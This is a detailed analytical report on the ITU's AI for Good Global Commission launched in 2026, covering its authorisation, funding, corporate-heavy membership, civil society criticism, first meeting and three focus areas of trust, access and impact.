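The ITU's papers from the spring contain no authorisation for the Commission either. On 30 March 2026 Bogdan-Martin sent the 48-state ITU Council a report on the agency's AI work. *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes a review of more than 100 activities, which it says are grounded in mandates from member states. It is detailed enough to include AI clubs for schoolchildren in five African countries, a farming advice service in Lesotho and a chatbot for finding ITU documents, but it does not mention the Commission, which Bogdan-Martin announced three months later.

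The Council met from 28 April to 8 May and "noted" that report, meaning it received the information without having to approve anything. The ITU's public summary of the session (2026) does not mention the Commission, though summaries leave things out and Bogdan-Martin may have told delegates about her plans privately. The session's chair, the Nigerian minister Bosun Tijani, became a founding commissioner, but his membership does not amount to the Council's consent.

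Bogdan-Martin most likely set up the Commission on her own authority as secretary-general. Resolution 214 already required her to keep working with other UN agencies through AI for Good, and an advisory group that cannot bind anyone may not need a vote. In 2024, the ITU and the International Cable Protection Committee, an industry association, had created a similar advisory body on protecting undersea cables, and the Council later received updates on its work.

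Creating the Commission this way was quick and avoided a dispute. The United States had forced a vote on the Scientific Panel in February and might have opposed another UN body on AI. But accountability is weaker, because governments did not get to debate the Commission's aims or approve its members, and they have no fixed date on which to review it. The Commission is also less secure, because a future secretary-general could presumably end it without asking anyone.

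### Who pays

The founding documents do not state who pays for the Commission. The ITU has promised a secretariat, which implies that it will provide at least some staff, but it has published no budget for them. It is also unknown whether Salesforce or any other member will contribute.

The ITU's AI work was short of money that spring. The March report refers to a request for more funding, on the grounds that AI for Good and other activities were growing. The ITU says the Council then divided more than 11 million Swiss francs of savings from 2025 among many uses, including short-term staff for AI for Good and other initiatives. The ITU has not said whether any of those staff work for the Commission.

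Outside funding would have a precedent, since the Broadband Commission thanked its donors when it closed. It would matter more here because if technology companies paid for the staff who draft recommendations on AI, they would have influence over the text before commissioners saw it. The commission could easily show who funds it by publishing a budget and a list of donors.

### What it can decide, and its place beside other UN bodies

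The Commission's founding texts task it with convening leaders, examining questions and issuing calls to action, which are short statements of shared priorities paired with concrete initiatives. It cannot make rules, order a company to test a model, fine one that refuses or require a government to change its laws. The ITU has no such powers to give it. No published text obliges commissioners to carry out the group's recommendations.

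The announcement claims a "unique position in the global AI landscape" for the Commission because its members include both people who build AI and people who make policy. The claim has some basis, but many other AI efforts are under way. The ITU counted 729 AI projects across the UN system in 2025, up from 406 the year before.

The Strategic Overview states that the Commission's work will "complement" that of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but does not explain how. Commissioners could base their advice on the Scientific Panel's findings, for example, or present it to governments at the Global Dialogue, but nothing requires them to do either. The ITU helps run the secretariats of both, so it could easily pass information between them and the Commission. That overlap also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which body is responsible for what.

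Munga wrote that how the Commission would complement the other UN initiatives "remains to be seen". In the week of the first meeting, a group of civil society organisations and academics asked the ITU, in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), to clarify the Commission's role in relation to both bodies so that they could decide where to put their effort. Their main complaint, however, was about the Commission's membership.

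## The 44 founding members and the dispute over who is missing

The people who signed that letter thought the Commission had too few members from civil society and universities. The membership list largely supports them. It also leaves out others they did not mention, including the US and Chinese governments and several of the biggest AI developers.

### The list

The names in the table come from Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026). Each person counts once, under the first post listed after their name.

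| Kind of member | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | 8 | Paul Kagame (Rwanda), Alar Karis (Estonia), Halla Tómasdóttir (Iceland), Zhaslan Madiyev (Kazakhstan), Emma Theofelus (Namibia), Bosun Tijani (Nigeria), Josephine Teo (Singapore), Cina Lawson (Togo) |
| International organisations | 6 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (ITU), Lerato Dorothy Mataboge (African Union), Alexander De Croo (UN Development Programme), Khaled El-Enany (UNESCO), Daren Tang (World Intellectual Property Organization), Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala (World Trade Organization) |
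| Companies: AI developers | 6 | Andy Jassy (Amazon), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), James Manyika (Google), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Ren Ito (Sakana AI) |
| Companies: other software | 2 | Marc Benioff (Salesforce), will.i.am (FYI.AI) |
| Companies: chips | 2 | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm) |
| Companies: telecoms | 6 | Sunil Bharti Mittal (Bharti Enterprises), Ralph Mupita (MTN), Christel Heydemann (Orange), Mukesh Ambani (Reliance Industries), Margherita Della Valle (Vodafone), Xu Ziyang (ZTE) |
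| Companies: other business and investment | 11 | Julie Sweet (Accenture, consulting), Denis Machuel (Adecco, staffing), Lakshmi Mittal (ArcelorMittal, steel), Cécile Béliot (Bel, cheese), Vishal Talwar (FedEx, parcels), Lu Zhang (Fusion Fund, venture capital), Anthony Tan (Grab, ride-hailing and delivery), David Schwimmer (LSEG, stock exchange and financial data), Albert Bourla (Pfizer, drugs), André Hoffmann (Roche, drugs), Chamath Palihapitiya (Social Capital, venture capital) |
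| Non-profit bodies | 2 | Jesper Brodin (The B Team), Eric Salobir (Human Technology Foundation) |
| Industry association | 1 | Vivek Badrinath (GSMA, mobile operators) |

A few classifications are debatable. The musician will.i.am is counted here as the founder of a software firm, but according to ITU he is also a goodwill ambassador for its AI Skills Coalition. Salesforce and Nvidia are better known for business software and chips, but they also build AI models. Reliance sells fuel and groceries as well as mobile service. These cases don't affect the main totals, which are 27 people from companies and investment firms, 8 from governments, 6 from international organisations, 2 from non-profits and 1 from an industry association.

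### The corporate majority

Companies therefore hold 61% of the seats, and business has 28 of the 44 if Badrinath is included. On the Broadband Commission in June 2025, companies had 17 of 47 seats, or 36%. Governments had a similar share on both bodies, so business seems to have gained its extra share mostly from international organisations.

UNICEF and the World Health Organization were on the Broadband Commission but have no seat on this one. Their absence is odd, because Benioff named health and education among the subjects of the first meeting, and the Strategic Overview includes the question of how AI affects the young. Two drug companies have seats, but no health ministry, hospital or health agency does. The Commission is also to study whether workers are ready for AI. Its members include the head of a staffing company but nobody from a trade union or the International Labour Organization,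 the UN's agency for work.

The corporate majority may matter less than it appears to, because its 27 members do not all have the same interests. A parcel company that buys AI would want a low price and would want the developer to pay when the AI goes wrong, while the developer would prefer the opposite. Accenture earns money by installing other companies' AI, so it gains from fast adoption whoever makes the models.

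The founding documents do not explain how commissioners reach decisions, and they may not vote at all. If they work by consensus, as the Broadband Commission did for its reports, any one large company could probably block a sentence it disliked. Having so many executives may have a bigger effect on which subjects the commission discusses in the first place.

Twelve of the 44 members are women. They hold half the seats for governments and international organisations (7 of 14), but only 5 of the 27 company seats. None of them comes from an AI developer, a software firm or a chip company.

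### Regions, and the eight African seats

The next table sorts governments by location and companies by headquarters. Accenture counts as European because it is based in Dublin.

| Region | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 4 | 1 |
| Asia | 2 | 5 |
| Europe | 2 | 8 |
| North America | 0 | 13 |
| Latin America, the Middle East and Oceania | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the 13 North American companies are from the United States, and the other, Cohere, is Canadian. The Scientific Panel, by contrast, may have no more than two members of any one nationality.

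The announcement promised to ensure "the participation of developing countries". The government membership fulfils that promise, since five of the eight governments run low- or middle-income countries, but only four of the 27 companies come from such countries: Bharti and Reliance from India, MTN from South Africa and ZTE from China. No Latin American government or company is on the Commission, though Carlos Slim of Mexico co-chaired the Broadband Commission for years.

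Africa did best, with eight seats according to *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026). That count is right if it includes Africans who lead global organisations. Six members hold posts in African institutions: Kagame, the ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, Mataboge of the African Union, and Mupita of MTN. The other two would be El-Enany, an Egyptian who runs UNESCO, and Okonjo-Iweala, a Nigerian who runs the World Trade Organization. Their jobs require them to serve all their member states, so they cannot easily argue for Africa in particular. Counting by birthplace would also add Manyika of Google, who was born in Zimbabwe.

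Munga uses a narrower measure and still finds that Africa has the largest group of policymakers, with five. Munga also notes that Vodafone and Orange have large African businesses, and sees an opportunity for the African members to agree on priorities and press for them together. This seems realistic, because the African Union has already adopted an AI strategy for the continent that they could start from.

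### Governments without a seat

The announcement referred to "Heads of State and Government". Three members are presidents, but only Kagame runs his country, as the presidents of Estonia and Iceland have largely ceremonial roles. The other five government members are ministers responsible for digital policy. They have less prestige than a president but may be more useful, since they can change a rule or a budget at home.

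None of the eight countries belongs to the G20 group of large economies. Excluding Nigeria, they have fewer than 60 million people combined. Tech Policy Press noted that the US and Chinese governments are absent, while American companies are heavily represented. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI law, has no seat either.

The United States' absence is easy to understand, because in February it had told the UN to stay out of AI governance. China's absence is more surprising, since its industry minister, Li Lecheng, opened a session at the July summit and Chinese institutions led much of the technical work there, including a project on how to test AI models. China evidently values the ITU, but it may see more value in writing the ITU's standards than in sitting on an advisory body. The ITU has not said whether it invited either government.

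These gaps limit what the members could settle among themselves. The governments on the Commission have power over some of its telecoms companies. MTN and Bharti's Airtel run the two largest mobile networks in Nigeria, for example, and Tijani's ministry sets telecoms policy there. If the three agreed on a way to make mobile data cheaper, they could carry it out. An agreement on how to test AI models before release would be much weaker, because the AI developers on the Commission are based in the United States, Canada and Japan, whose governments would not be party to it.

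Axios mentioned a Saudi policymaker who is not on the official list. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, also mentioned a Saudi member, but it took the names from Axios, so its report is not independent confirmation. Neither Axios nor the ITU has explained the difference. The policymaker may have withdrawn or not yet accepted the invitation, or Axios may have made a mistake.

### AI developers with and without a seat

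Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are the best-known AI developers on the Commission. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, and Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, are much smaller.

The Commission has no members from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Meta, Elon Musk's companies or Mistral, the leading French developer. China's only representative is ZTE, which mainly makes telecoms equipment. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other Chinese companies behind the most widely used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not represented. Their absence matters most for the Commission's work on access, since a free model that runs on local computers is often the cheapest option for a hospital or school in a poor country. The Scientific Panel is better placed on this point because its member Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud.

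The absences also matter for trust. If the members promised to publish more about how they test their models, customers could still turn to OpenAI or Meta, which would have made no such promise. The member companies might then agree to less for fear of losing business.

Amazon and Cohere sent their chief executives, but some other developers with seats sent people who are not in charge of the models. Anthropic's member is Jack Clark, a co-founder who is now its head of public benefit. Microsoft's is Brad Smith, its president, who has long handled its legal affairs and government relations. Clark and Smith are sensible choices for a body that discusses policy, and both can presumably get a message to their chief executives.

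### The open letter

The signatories wrote to Bogdan-Martin during the week of 6–10 July, when many of them were in Geneva for the Global Dialogue and the summit. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), published on 9 July, gives their number as more than 45. The letter lists 48 names, 37 organisations and 11 individuals, although two of the organisations, "Amaranta" and "ONG Amaranta Chile", are probably the same group.

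The organisations include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online. Eight are African. Latin America has no government or company on the Commission, but several of the Commission's critics are from the region, including Derechos Digitales of Chile and Fundación Karisma of Colombia. Academics such as Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics also signed, as did a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, signed as an individual.

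The letter's tone is friendly. The signatories welcomed the Commission and praised the ITU's work on AI, including its help with the Global Dialogue, which they thought had made a real effort to include them. They called governments and industry "indispensable" but objected to these two groups shaping AI governance by themselves.

In the argument ECNL published, the signatories say governments accepted at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) that they and the private sector could not deal with fast-changing technology without civil society, academics and technical experts, because each group brings different knowledge and a different kind of legitimacy. The ITU has been one of the main guardians of this idea for more than twenty years. The signatories therefore wrote that a commission with so little civil society is "difficult to reconcile" with the ITU's own principles.

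The signatories also argued on practical grounds that AI governance would be less trusted and less effective without civil society groups and academics. Both study how AI affects privacy, children, workers and the environment, and they often tell policymakers what affected people have experienced. The signatories complained that many international bodies consult them only after setting priorities, when it is too late to change much.

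The WSIS argument is good but not conclusive. WSIS texts reserve policy authority for states and do not require every advisory group to include everyone, so Bogdan-Martin was probably free to choose whom she liked. But the UN General Assembly had restated the principle only seven months earlier. According to Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs Procedural Recommendations* (2026), the Assembly's text names governments, the private sector, civil society, international organisations, "the technical and academic communities" and youth. The Commission has many members from the first two groups and a few international organisations, but no representative of universities, independent technical bodies or young people.

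A simpler argument starts from the Commission's website, where it describes itself as "a high-level multistakeholder group". It is fair to ask whether that description is true, regardless of what WSIS requires.

The first of the signatories' two requests was for independent civil society and academic participation "within the Commission itself", along with a regular way for outside groups to contribute to its work. They did not ask for a particular number of seats or propose any names. Independence matters because a charity that depends on a commissioner's company for money might not feel able to criticise that company.

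The second request was for a clear explanation of how the Commission fits in with the UN's other AI bodies. Small charities need this partly because they may only have the money to send one person to Geneva for a few days, and have to decide which meeting is worth attending.

Later that month, Munga suggested an answer in which the Scientific Panel would set out the risks and opportunities in its annual report and the Commission would then work out practical responses. Resolution 79/325 gives this some support, since it encourages UN agencies such as the ITU to take the panel's work into account when they help countries build AI capacity. But the founders have not adopted the idea.

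### Other critics

Livingstone, who studies children's safety online, told Tech Policy Press that she had signed because she thought groups working directly with marginalised or vulnerable people hear soonest from those harmed by AI. She accepted that governments were doing their best.

The Commission's planned question about chatbots and young people is a good test of this. The commissioner from Google may well have data on how millions of pupils use a chatbot, but a teacher or a children's charity is more likely to notice that a pupil has stopped trying to write without one. UNESCO works on education and could supply some of what teachers and charities know, but its members are governments and it works mostly through ministries.

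Giulio Coppi, senior humanitarian officer at the digital rights group Access Now, complained mainly about the summit. He told Tech Policy Press that experts at the Global Dialogue had warned of humanitarian harm from AI, and that the summit had then spent the week "listening to what the industry say 'good' means". Access Now did not sign the letter and was planning its own event, called "Not AI for Good", for the following week.

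Common Dreams had objected before the official list came out. It called the Commission "full of Big Tech executives" and predicted that the public would be sceptical, citing polls in which people expressed little confidence in large technology companies and opposed data centres near their homes. It also noted that a week earlier António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had told AI companies to disclose how much carbon, water and land their systems use, and that a UN agency was now inviting some of the same companies to join a commission.

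Ten of the 44 members come from AI, software or chip companies, and a few of those companies are small, so Common Dreams exaggerated when it called the Commission "full of Big Tech executives." It relied on the names in Axios, which had picked out the famous ones. It would be more accurate to call the Commission full of executives, including some from steel and cheese companies.

### Whether civil society is really absent

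Tech Policy Press described civil society and academic voices as "missing" and reported Livingstone's view that the Commission had excluded civil society. The claim about civil society needs checking, because two members come from non-profit bodies.

Jesper Brodin chairs The B Team, a non-profit that brings business leaders together to campaign for more responsible companies. He is also a senior adviser to the IKEA Foundation and used to run IKEA's main retail business. The B Team sometimes asks companies to do things that cost them money, but it represents reform-minded executives, and the Commission already has plenty of executives. President Tómasdóttir of Iceland, another commissioner, was The B Team's chief executive before she took office.

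Father Eric Salobir is a better example. He is a Catholic priest who leads the Human Technology Foundation, which works on the ethics of technology, and he is also listed as an "Expert to the Holy See". The list gives no government or company post for him, so by most definitions he represents civil society. But one such member out of 44 is very few, and he is unlikely to know much about, say, how content moderators in Kenya are treated.

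The signatories were more careful than the press. They wrote of the "apparent absence of meaningful" representation and later, accurately, of the "limited presence" of civil society.

The claim that academics are missing is correct. No member is on the list because of a university post. President Karis of Estonia is a geneticist and former university rector, and El-Enany is an Egyptologist, but both are there because of the offices they now hold. The Commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which did have members from universities.

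### The case for the membership

The founders make a good case that people who build and deploy AI should sit beside those who make policy. AI developers know things about their systems that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as which safety tests a model failed before its release. Companies that use AI know whether it works outside a demonstration. A chief executive can also promise the company's money or staff and deliver them, which matters a lot because the commission cannot compel anyone to act.

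Munga applies this argument to Africa, which has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity. African governments have proposed a $60 billion fund for AI, but it has not yet started. She thinks the Commission's many private-sector members could help raise such funding. The commissioners include people from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which build data centres around the world and could pay for one in Lagos or Kigali.

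But Munga also sees a danger in relying on them. A few companies and countries already control most of the technology. If the same companies bring AI to Africa, they may gain even more control, and African users may be left with models that do not support their languages. For instance, a company might offer a health ministry free computing power for a few years, and the ministry would find it hard to leave after building its systems around the offer. An independent expert on the Commission could point out this risk before anyone signed.

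The case for the current membership justifies including companies, which the signatories agreed with, but it does not justify leaving others out. Size could be a reason, since 44 people is already a lot for one meeting, though the Broadband Commission usually had about 50, so there is room for a few more. Executives might also speak more freely without campaigners present, but none of the founders has made that argument, and it would fit poorly with their emphasis on trust.

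Benioff said the Commission would include people who "represent communities". He may have meant the ministers, who represent their citizens, though a minister whose career depends on attracting AI companies might be slow to report problems with them. Another commissioner, Tómasdóttir, came closer to the critics' position. According to the Office of the President of Iceland's *No one country or actor can govern artificial intelligence* (2026), she told the summit that no generation should have to live with decisions it had no part in shaping. She wanted young people to help make AI policy.

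The ITU has not publicly answered the letter. Its 10 July closing statement on the summit mentions civil society among those who attended the week's events but does not refer to the letter or the Commission's membership.

### Changes to the website

The AI for Good Global Commission has come closest to responding by changing its *About the Commission* page. On 30 June, two days before the launch, the page still listed civil society. By 19 August the Commission had removed civil society and added a sentence promising that new commissioners would expand "the breadth of expertise and stakeholder perspectives". Both versions included the word "multistakeholder".

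The dates do not prove that the ITU deleted the reference to civil society because of the letter. The announcement of 2 July had already described the members as leaders from government, business and international organisations, so someone may just have noticed that the page did not match. The deletion made the page more accurate, but it also removed a claim that critics could have held the Commission to.

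The Office of the President of Iceland quoted the sentence about new commissioners on 9 July, so the ITU must have added it between 30 June and that date. It may have been a quick reply to the letter, or the founders may have already planned a second round of invitations. By 11 August the same sentence was on the AI for Good Global Commission's home page. The website does not give a number, a date or a way to apply. The phrase "stakeholder perspectives" suggests that the missing groups will be included, but adding more companies would also fit that wording.

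New members from civil society would join after some decisions had been made. The 30 June page listed the three focus areas more than a week before the commissioners first met. This is close to what the signatories complained about, though most of the presidents and chief executives may not have had much say either. The focus areas could still change, since according to the page the Commission intends to keep revisiting its priorities as AI develops.

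## The first meeting and the planned work programme

In Geneva on 8 July 2026, Kagame gave a speech to the AI for Good summit, launched the Commission in a public conversation with Benioff, and then led its first meeting with Benioff and Bogdan-Martin. Journalists covered the speech and the conversation in some detail, but very little is on record about the meeting.

### The public events of 8 July

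Kagame's speech was mostly about Africa. According to allAfrica's *Kagame Says Investing in Africa's AI Solutions a Win for Everyone* (2026), he said the continent would have the world's largest and fastest-growing workforce by 2050, and that young Africans were already building AI products and deserved investment.

In the conversation with Benioff, which Bogdan-Martin moderated, Kagame argued that neither governments nor companies alone could deliver what people expect from AI, according to allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). He also admitted that he had wanted a break after his years on the Broadband Commission.

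"This is not a rulemaking body," Benioff said of the Commission in *‘I Thought I Needed a Break’*, a report by the Rwandan news outlet KT Press. "This is a conversation." But President Kagame said "the objective isn't just to have a conversation," according to his website, paulkagame.rw. Umunota reported that he made a similar remark when he opened the first meeting.

These remarks are compatible, since a group that makes no rules can still start projects, and Benioff had told Axios that he wanted the members to act together. But a conversation can succeed if people simply turn up and talk honestly, while Kagame's standard requires something to happen afterwards.

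Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, was the most specific about what the Commission should do. Bogdan-Martin asked her about it that day at a public session introducing the Commission. Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Response*, wanted three things that countries would struggle to achieve alone. First, she wanted countries to share experience of what works. Second, she wanted guidance on how a country can stay free to choose what AI it buys, from whom and on what terms. Third, she wanted help in making a country's use of AI last, because individual projects would "clearly not" be enough.

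### Who attended and what they agreed

At least four commissioners attended the meeting: Kagame, Benioff, Bogdan-Martin and President Tómasdóttir, whose presence the Office of the President of Iceland confirmed. Teo almost certainly attended too. She was on stage in Geneva that day, and *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (2026), a notice from her ministry, MDDI, gave the meeting as one of the reasons for her trip. The musician will.i.am may also have attended, as he took part in summit events that week.

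The ITU does not appear to have published an attendance list, so it is unclear whether the other 38 attended, sent deputies or were absent. A list would be useful because deputies, unlike chief executives, usually need approval before they can promise money.

The ITU does not appear to have published minutes either. Its closing statement on 10 July had one sentence on the discussion, reporting that commissioners "called for urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions" and highlighted AI's potential. The statement does not mention any decision or project, or specify who should act. IISD (2026), a think tank that reports on UN meetings, repeated the sentence almost word for word and added nothing about the Commission.

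The table compares that summary with what Benioff told Axios a week before the meeting, and with what the ITU announced on the day.

| Benioff, 1 July | ITU, 8 July | ITU, 10 July |
|---|---|---|
| "ensuring trust and safety" | "strengthen trust" | "trust" |
| "strengthening AI infrastructure" | "expand access" | "equitable access" |
| "accelerating AI's impact on health, education, food security and disaster response" | "unlock AI's potential to solve real-world challenges" | "real-world AI solutions" |

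The summary of 10 July keeps all three subjects but describes them more vaguely. It omits safety and the four fields that Benioff had named. It is so similar to the announcement of 8 July that the ITU could have written it before the meeting.

The ITU has not shown that the meeting settled anything. The commissioners may have spent an hour on flood warnings or hospital software, which a press officer then summarised as "solutions", or they may have had time for little more than introductions.

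The first meeting did not change the programme, at least on paper. The three focus areas were on the AI for Good Global Commission's website by 30 June, eight days before the commissioners first met, and their wording was the same on the *About Us* page on 19 August. According to the page, the Commission itself "has identified" these areas, but they were posted before its members had met. The founders may have consulted members by email beforehand.

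### Convene, examine, advocate

According to the June version of its *About Us* page, the AI for Good Global Commission will convene leaders, examine questions about AI, and advocate by issuing calls to action.

The commission is to meet once a year, at the AI for Good summit. This is convenient because many commissioners would be in Geneva anyway and can talk there to engineers, aid agencies and officials. But a year is a long time between meetings for a group working on AI. The founders promise to keep revisiting their priorities "as new capabilities emerge", which the full group can only do together at these meetings. The commissioners called for urgent action in July 2026 and are not due to meet again until the 2027 summit.

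The timing could also make it harder for the Commission to work with the Global Dialogue, which next meets in New York in May 2027. In 2026 the Commission met the day after the Global Dialogue closed. If the 2027 summit is in July again, the Commission will meet about two months after the Dialogue. It could still send governments a paper before the Dialogue, but it would have to agree on the text without meeting.

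The page has the least detail on examining. It repeats the first topic from the Strategic Overview and adds that the results will "inform responses" to opportunities and risks, but it does not identify who will do the research. The Broadband Commission gave much of this work to its working groups. Without such groups, the research would probably fall to ITU staff or experts from the members' own companies.

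The planned output is the call to action, which combines shared priorities with "concrete initiatives". The initiatives matter more because each needs someone to run it and pay for it, while almost any group of leaders can agree that AI should be trustworthy.

The ITU's sentence of 10 July lists shared priorities but has no initiative attached, so it is not a call to action by this definition, and the ITU did not present it as one.

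The Icelandic presidency instead describes the Commission's task as making policy recommendations. The Broadband Commission made more than seventy recommendations in its annual reports, mostly for others to carry out. A call to action could be better, because commissioners could start with their own organisations. For instance, if Vodafone's chief executive signs a statement on cheaper data, customers can reasonably ask what Vodafone has done about its prices.

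The initiatives may turn out to be existing projects. The ITU already runs many AI projects, some of them with commissioners. In her summit speech, Bogdan-Martin mentioned a scheme in which the ITU, will.i.am and Google are training thousands of students and teachers in AI and robotics, starting in five countries. Two of the three partners have seats on the Commission, so it could easily adopt the scheme as its own. This would achieve something only if it brought in more money or more countries.

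### AI Trust

The first focus area is meant to examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI while enabling innovation and "economic resilience". The page does not explain these phrases.

"Level" could mean how strict an intervention should be. For example, a government could leave a chatbot that advises patients alone, ask the developer to publish its test results, require an outside body to check it, or ban it until it passes such a check. "Level" could also mean who has jurisdiction, from a city to the UN.

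"Sources" presumably means who intervenes. For the chatbot, that could be the developer, the hospital, a health regulator or a standards body. A developer can change or drop its own rules in a day. A law takes years but is harder to escape. A standard is somewhere in between, since it is voluntary until a buyer or a regulator requires it. Bogdan-Martin, whose agency produces standards, favours them and described them in her speech as a way to build a value into how AI operates.

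The word "appropriate" allows the Commission to conclude that AI needs less intervention than it has now. Some companies on the Commission might welcome that. Others, such as the hospital suppliers and banks' data providers that buy AI from them, may want somebody to check the AI first.

Munga takes a broader view of AI Trust. The harms she lists include the exploitation of workers who label data for AI systems, governments using AI to track down their critics, and security incidents involving AI agents. The Commission may find surveillance awkward to discuss, since eight of its members hold office in national governments, but drafting laws might be easier. Munga notes that Nigeria is working on an AI law, and the country's digital minister, Bosun Tijani, is a commissioner. He could ask the developers on the Commission to comment on a real draft, which would be more useful than debating intervention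 in general.

A checkable result for AI Trust might be a promise by the six AI developers on the Commission to publish the safety tests they run before each release, starting on a fixed date. Another could be a signed agreement between Singapore and Rwanda that a product tested in Singapore need not repeat the same test in Rwanda. This would fit the aim of Teo's ministry in Singapore, which wants AI governance to be "portable and interoperable across borders".

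The founders have undertaken only to examine the question, so a report that reached no conclusion would meet their commitment. The most concrete step on trust that week came from elsewhere in the ITU, when AI for Good announced a Focus Group on Agentic AI. The group, which is separate from the Commission, will develop ways to give AI agents a trusted identity and keep their behaviour accountable.

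### AI Access

The second focus area, worded much more ambitiously than the first, is "closing the infrastructure and skills gap" so that countries, especially developing ones, can deploy AI "rapidly and responsibly".

The infrastructure gap has several layers, and each depends on the one below. AI needs electricity, which only 53% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have, according to World Bank figures that Munga cites. Most AI products also need an internet connection, and 2.2 billion people worldwide are offline. AI also needs computing power, and Munga writes that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists can get as much as they need, so trained engineers may be unable to do their work.

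The African Development Bank estimates that the continent's infrastructure funding falls short by $68 billion to $100 billion a year. The AI fund that African governments have proposed would hold $60 billion if fully funded, which is less than one year's shortfall. The comparison is rough, because the bank's figure presumably includes roads and water. Still, it suggests that the commissioners could help particular data centres or networks but could not close the gap by themselves.

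Skills training is cheaper to provide, and the ITU's existing courses are a start. But training does not help much if graduates have nowhere to use it. Munga points out that African economies have too few formal jobs for the talent they already produce. She wants young people to learn how to build products they can sell, and thinks the companies on the Commission could help.

Access also does not guarantee that AI will be useful. Singapore has good networks, and Teo said it probably has one of the world's highest rates of generative AI use per person, but she thought getting value from AI in companies, industries and the country as a whole was the bigger challenge. Bogdan-Martin said developed countries are adopting AI more than twice as fast as developing ones. If they are still working out how to benefit, a poorer country could spend a lot on data centres and get little back.

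Teo's request for buying advice fits here too. A small country negotiating with a large cloud company has little bargaining power and may have nobody who has handled such a contract before. The Commission includes both buyers and sellers, so it could draft model terms, such as a right to move data to another supplier at a fixed cost. The sellers would have to accept terms that made it easier for customers to leave, and their response would be a good test of how far they will go against their own interests.

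The Commission could easily set a numerical target for AI Access, such as raising the share of African AI specialists with enough computing power from 5% to 20% by 2030. The 5% figure provides a baseline, which the Broadband Commission lacked for some of its targets. The cloud and chip companies on the Commission could supply much of the computing power.

The page on AI Access has no figure for money, people or countries, and no date by which the gap should close. The ITU has used such figures elsewhere. On 10 July it announced that its Partner2Connect coalition had passed its target of $100 billion for connectivity. That total counts pledges rather than finished networks, so it probably overstates the coalition's progress, but it can be checked.

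### AI Impact

Under its third focus area, the Commission will identify "the global challenges best addressed by AI" and then forge "the public-private commitments needed to fast-track solutions at scale".

Benioff had already named four fields, which the ITU's announcement on the day of the meeting also listed among the areas where the summit would show AI at work. Three of them (health, education and food) also match the African Union's priorities for AI, which Munga lists as agriculture, health, education and climate change. Agreeing on a field should therefore be fairly easy, but choosing a problem within it will be harder.

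To identify the problems "best addressed by AI", the Commission would have to compare AI with cheaper, more conventional remedies. A clinic without blood pressure monitors, for example, would probably save more mothers by buying some than by installing a chatbot. The commissioners who sell AI have little reason to suggest such comparisons, so the job may fall to those from governments and UN agencies.

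In a public-private commitment, a government and a company each promise something that the other cannot provide. For Bogdan-Martin's example of the pregnant woman who asks for advice in Kiswahili, a developer such as Google or Anthropic could improve its model's answers in the language and pay to have them tested. Rwanda, where Kiswahili is an official language, could have doctors check the advice and train midwives to use it. The government would depend on the company for the model, and clinics might not trust the model without the government's involvement.

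"At scale" means beyond small trials, which is where many such projects end. Teo's ministry also wants to move past them, and Singapore's plans are a good model of how to be specific. The country has chosen four sectors that make up 40% of its economy, and one of its goals is to double or triple the number of aircraft it can handle. It will be obvious in a few years whether it has met that goal.

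A checkable commitment on Kiswahili would specify the partners, budget, date and a measure, such as the share of test questions about pre-eclampsia that the chatbot answers correctly. Someone other than the developer would have to run the test.

AI Impact comes closest to promising a result because the page mentions commitments, and a reader in 2027 will be able to ask which ones the Commission has secured. But the page does not specify how many there will be, who will make them or what happens if a partner drops out.

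### What the programme lacks

Neither the website nor the AI for Good Global Commission's Strategic Overview contains a target or a deadline, and the only scheduled event is the annual meeting. The founders have not announced any working groups or published a budget. They have also not required the Commission to report its progress to the ITU's member states, the UN General Assembly or the public.

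Some of this is normal for a body that had met once. The Broadband Commission also started without targets, so it would be reasonable to give the new Commission until its second meeting to set its own.

The lack of working groups is a more immediate problem. Commissioners meet for at most a few days a year, and someone has to draft proposals, find partners and settle disagreements between meetings. For example, a small group on buying AI, with Teo, one of the cloud companies and an African minister, could bring a draft contract to the 2027 meeting. If nobody does this work, the commissioners will arrive with little to decide.

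The lack of a duty to report may matter most in the long run. The Broadband Commission published its annual report even when the figures were disappointing, which is why outsiders can judge its record. The new Commission's website offers updates on "reports, events and key developments", but that does not commit the Commission to writing any reports of its own. A company could promise free computing power to ten universities at one summit and deliver it to two by the next, and nobody would have to report the shortfall. The ITU could prevent this cheaply by publishing a list of every commitment, who made it and what they have done since.

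## What the Commission can influence, and its record to December 2026

The best source on what followed the July meeting is the AI for Good Global Commission's website. On 19 August 2026, the Commission was still promising there that new commissioners would join, but it gave no names or dates. It may have added members, met or published something since then. The ITU and its member states were much more visible that autumn, and some of their actions affect the Commission.

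### July to September

On 31 July the ITU launched an AI for Good Lab for developing economies. The lab is meant to offer them policy support, training and public AI infrastructure, according to a Chinese-language press release, PR Newswire's *国际电联推出AI for Good实验室，助力发展中经济体规模化部署负责任AI* (2026). This work is very close to the Commission's AI Access focus area, but the lab is an ITU programme.

In early September the ITU held a three-day policy forum in Nassau, the Bahamas. Gibson (2026) reported in *Global dialogue shapes unified digital policy priorities* that governments, companies, academics, civil society and technical experts adopted a set of "Opinions" there. The ITU can evidently bring in the groups that the July open letter listed as missing from the Commission.

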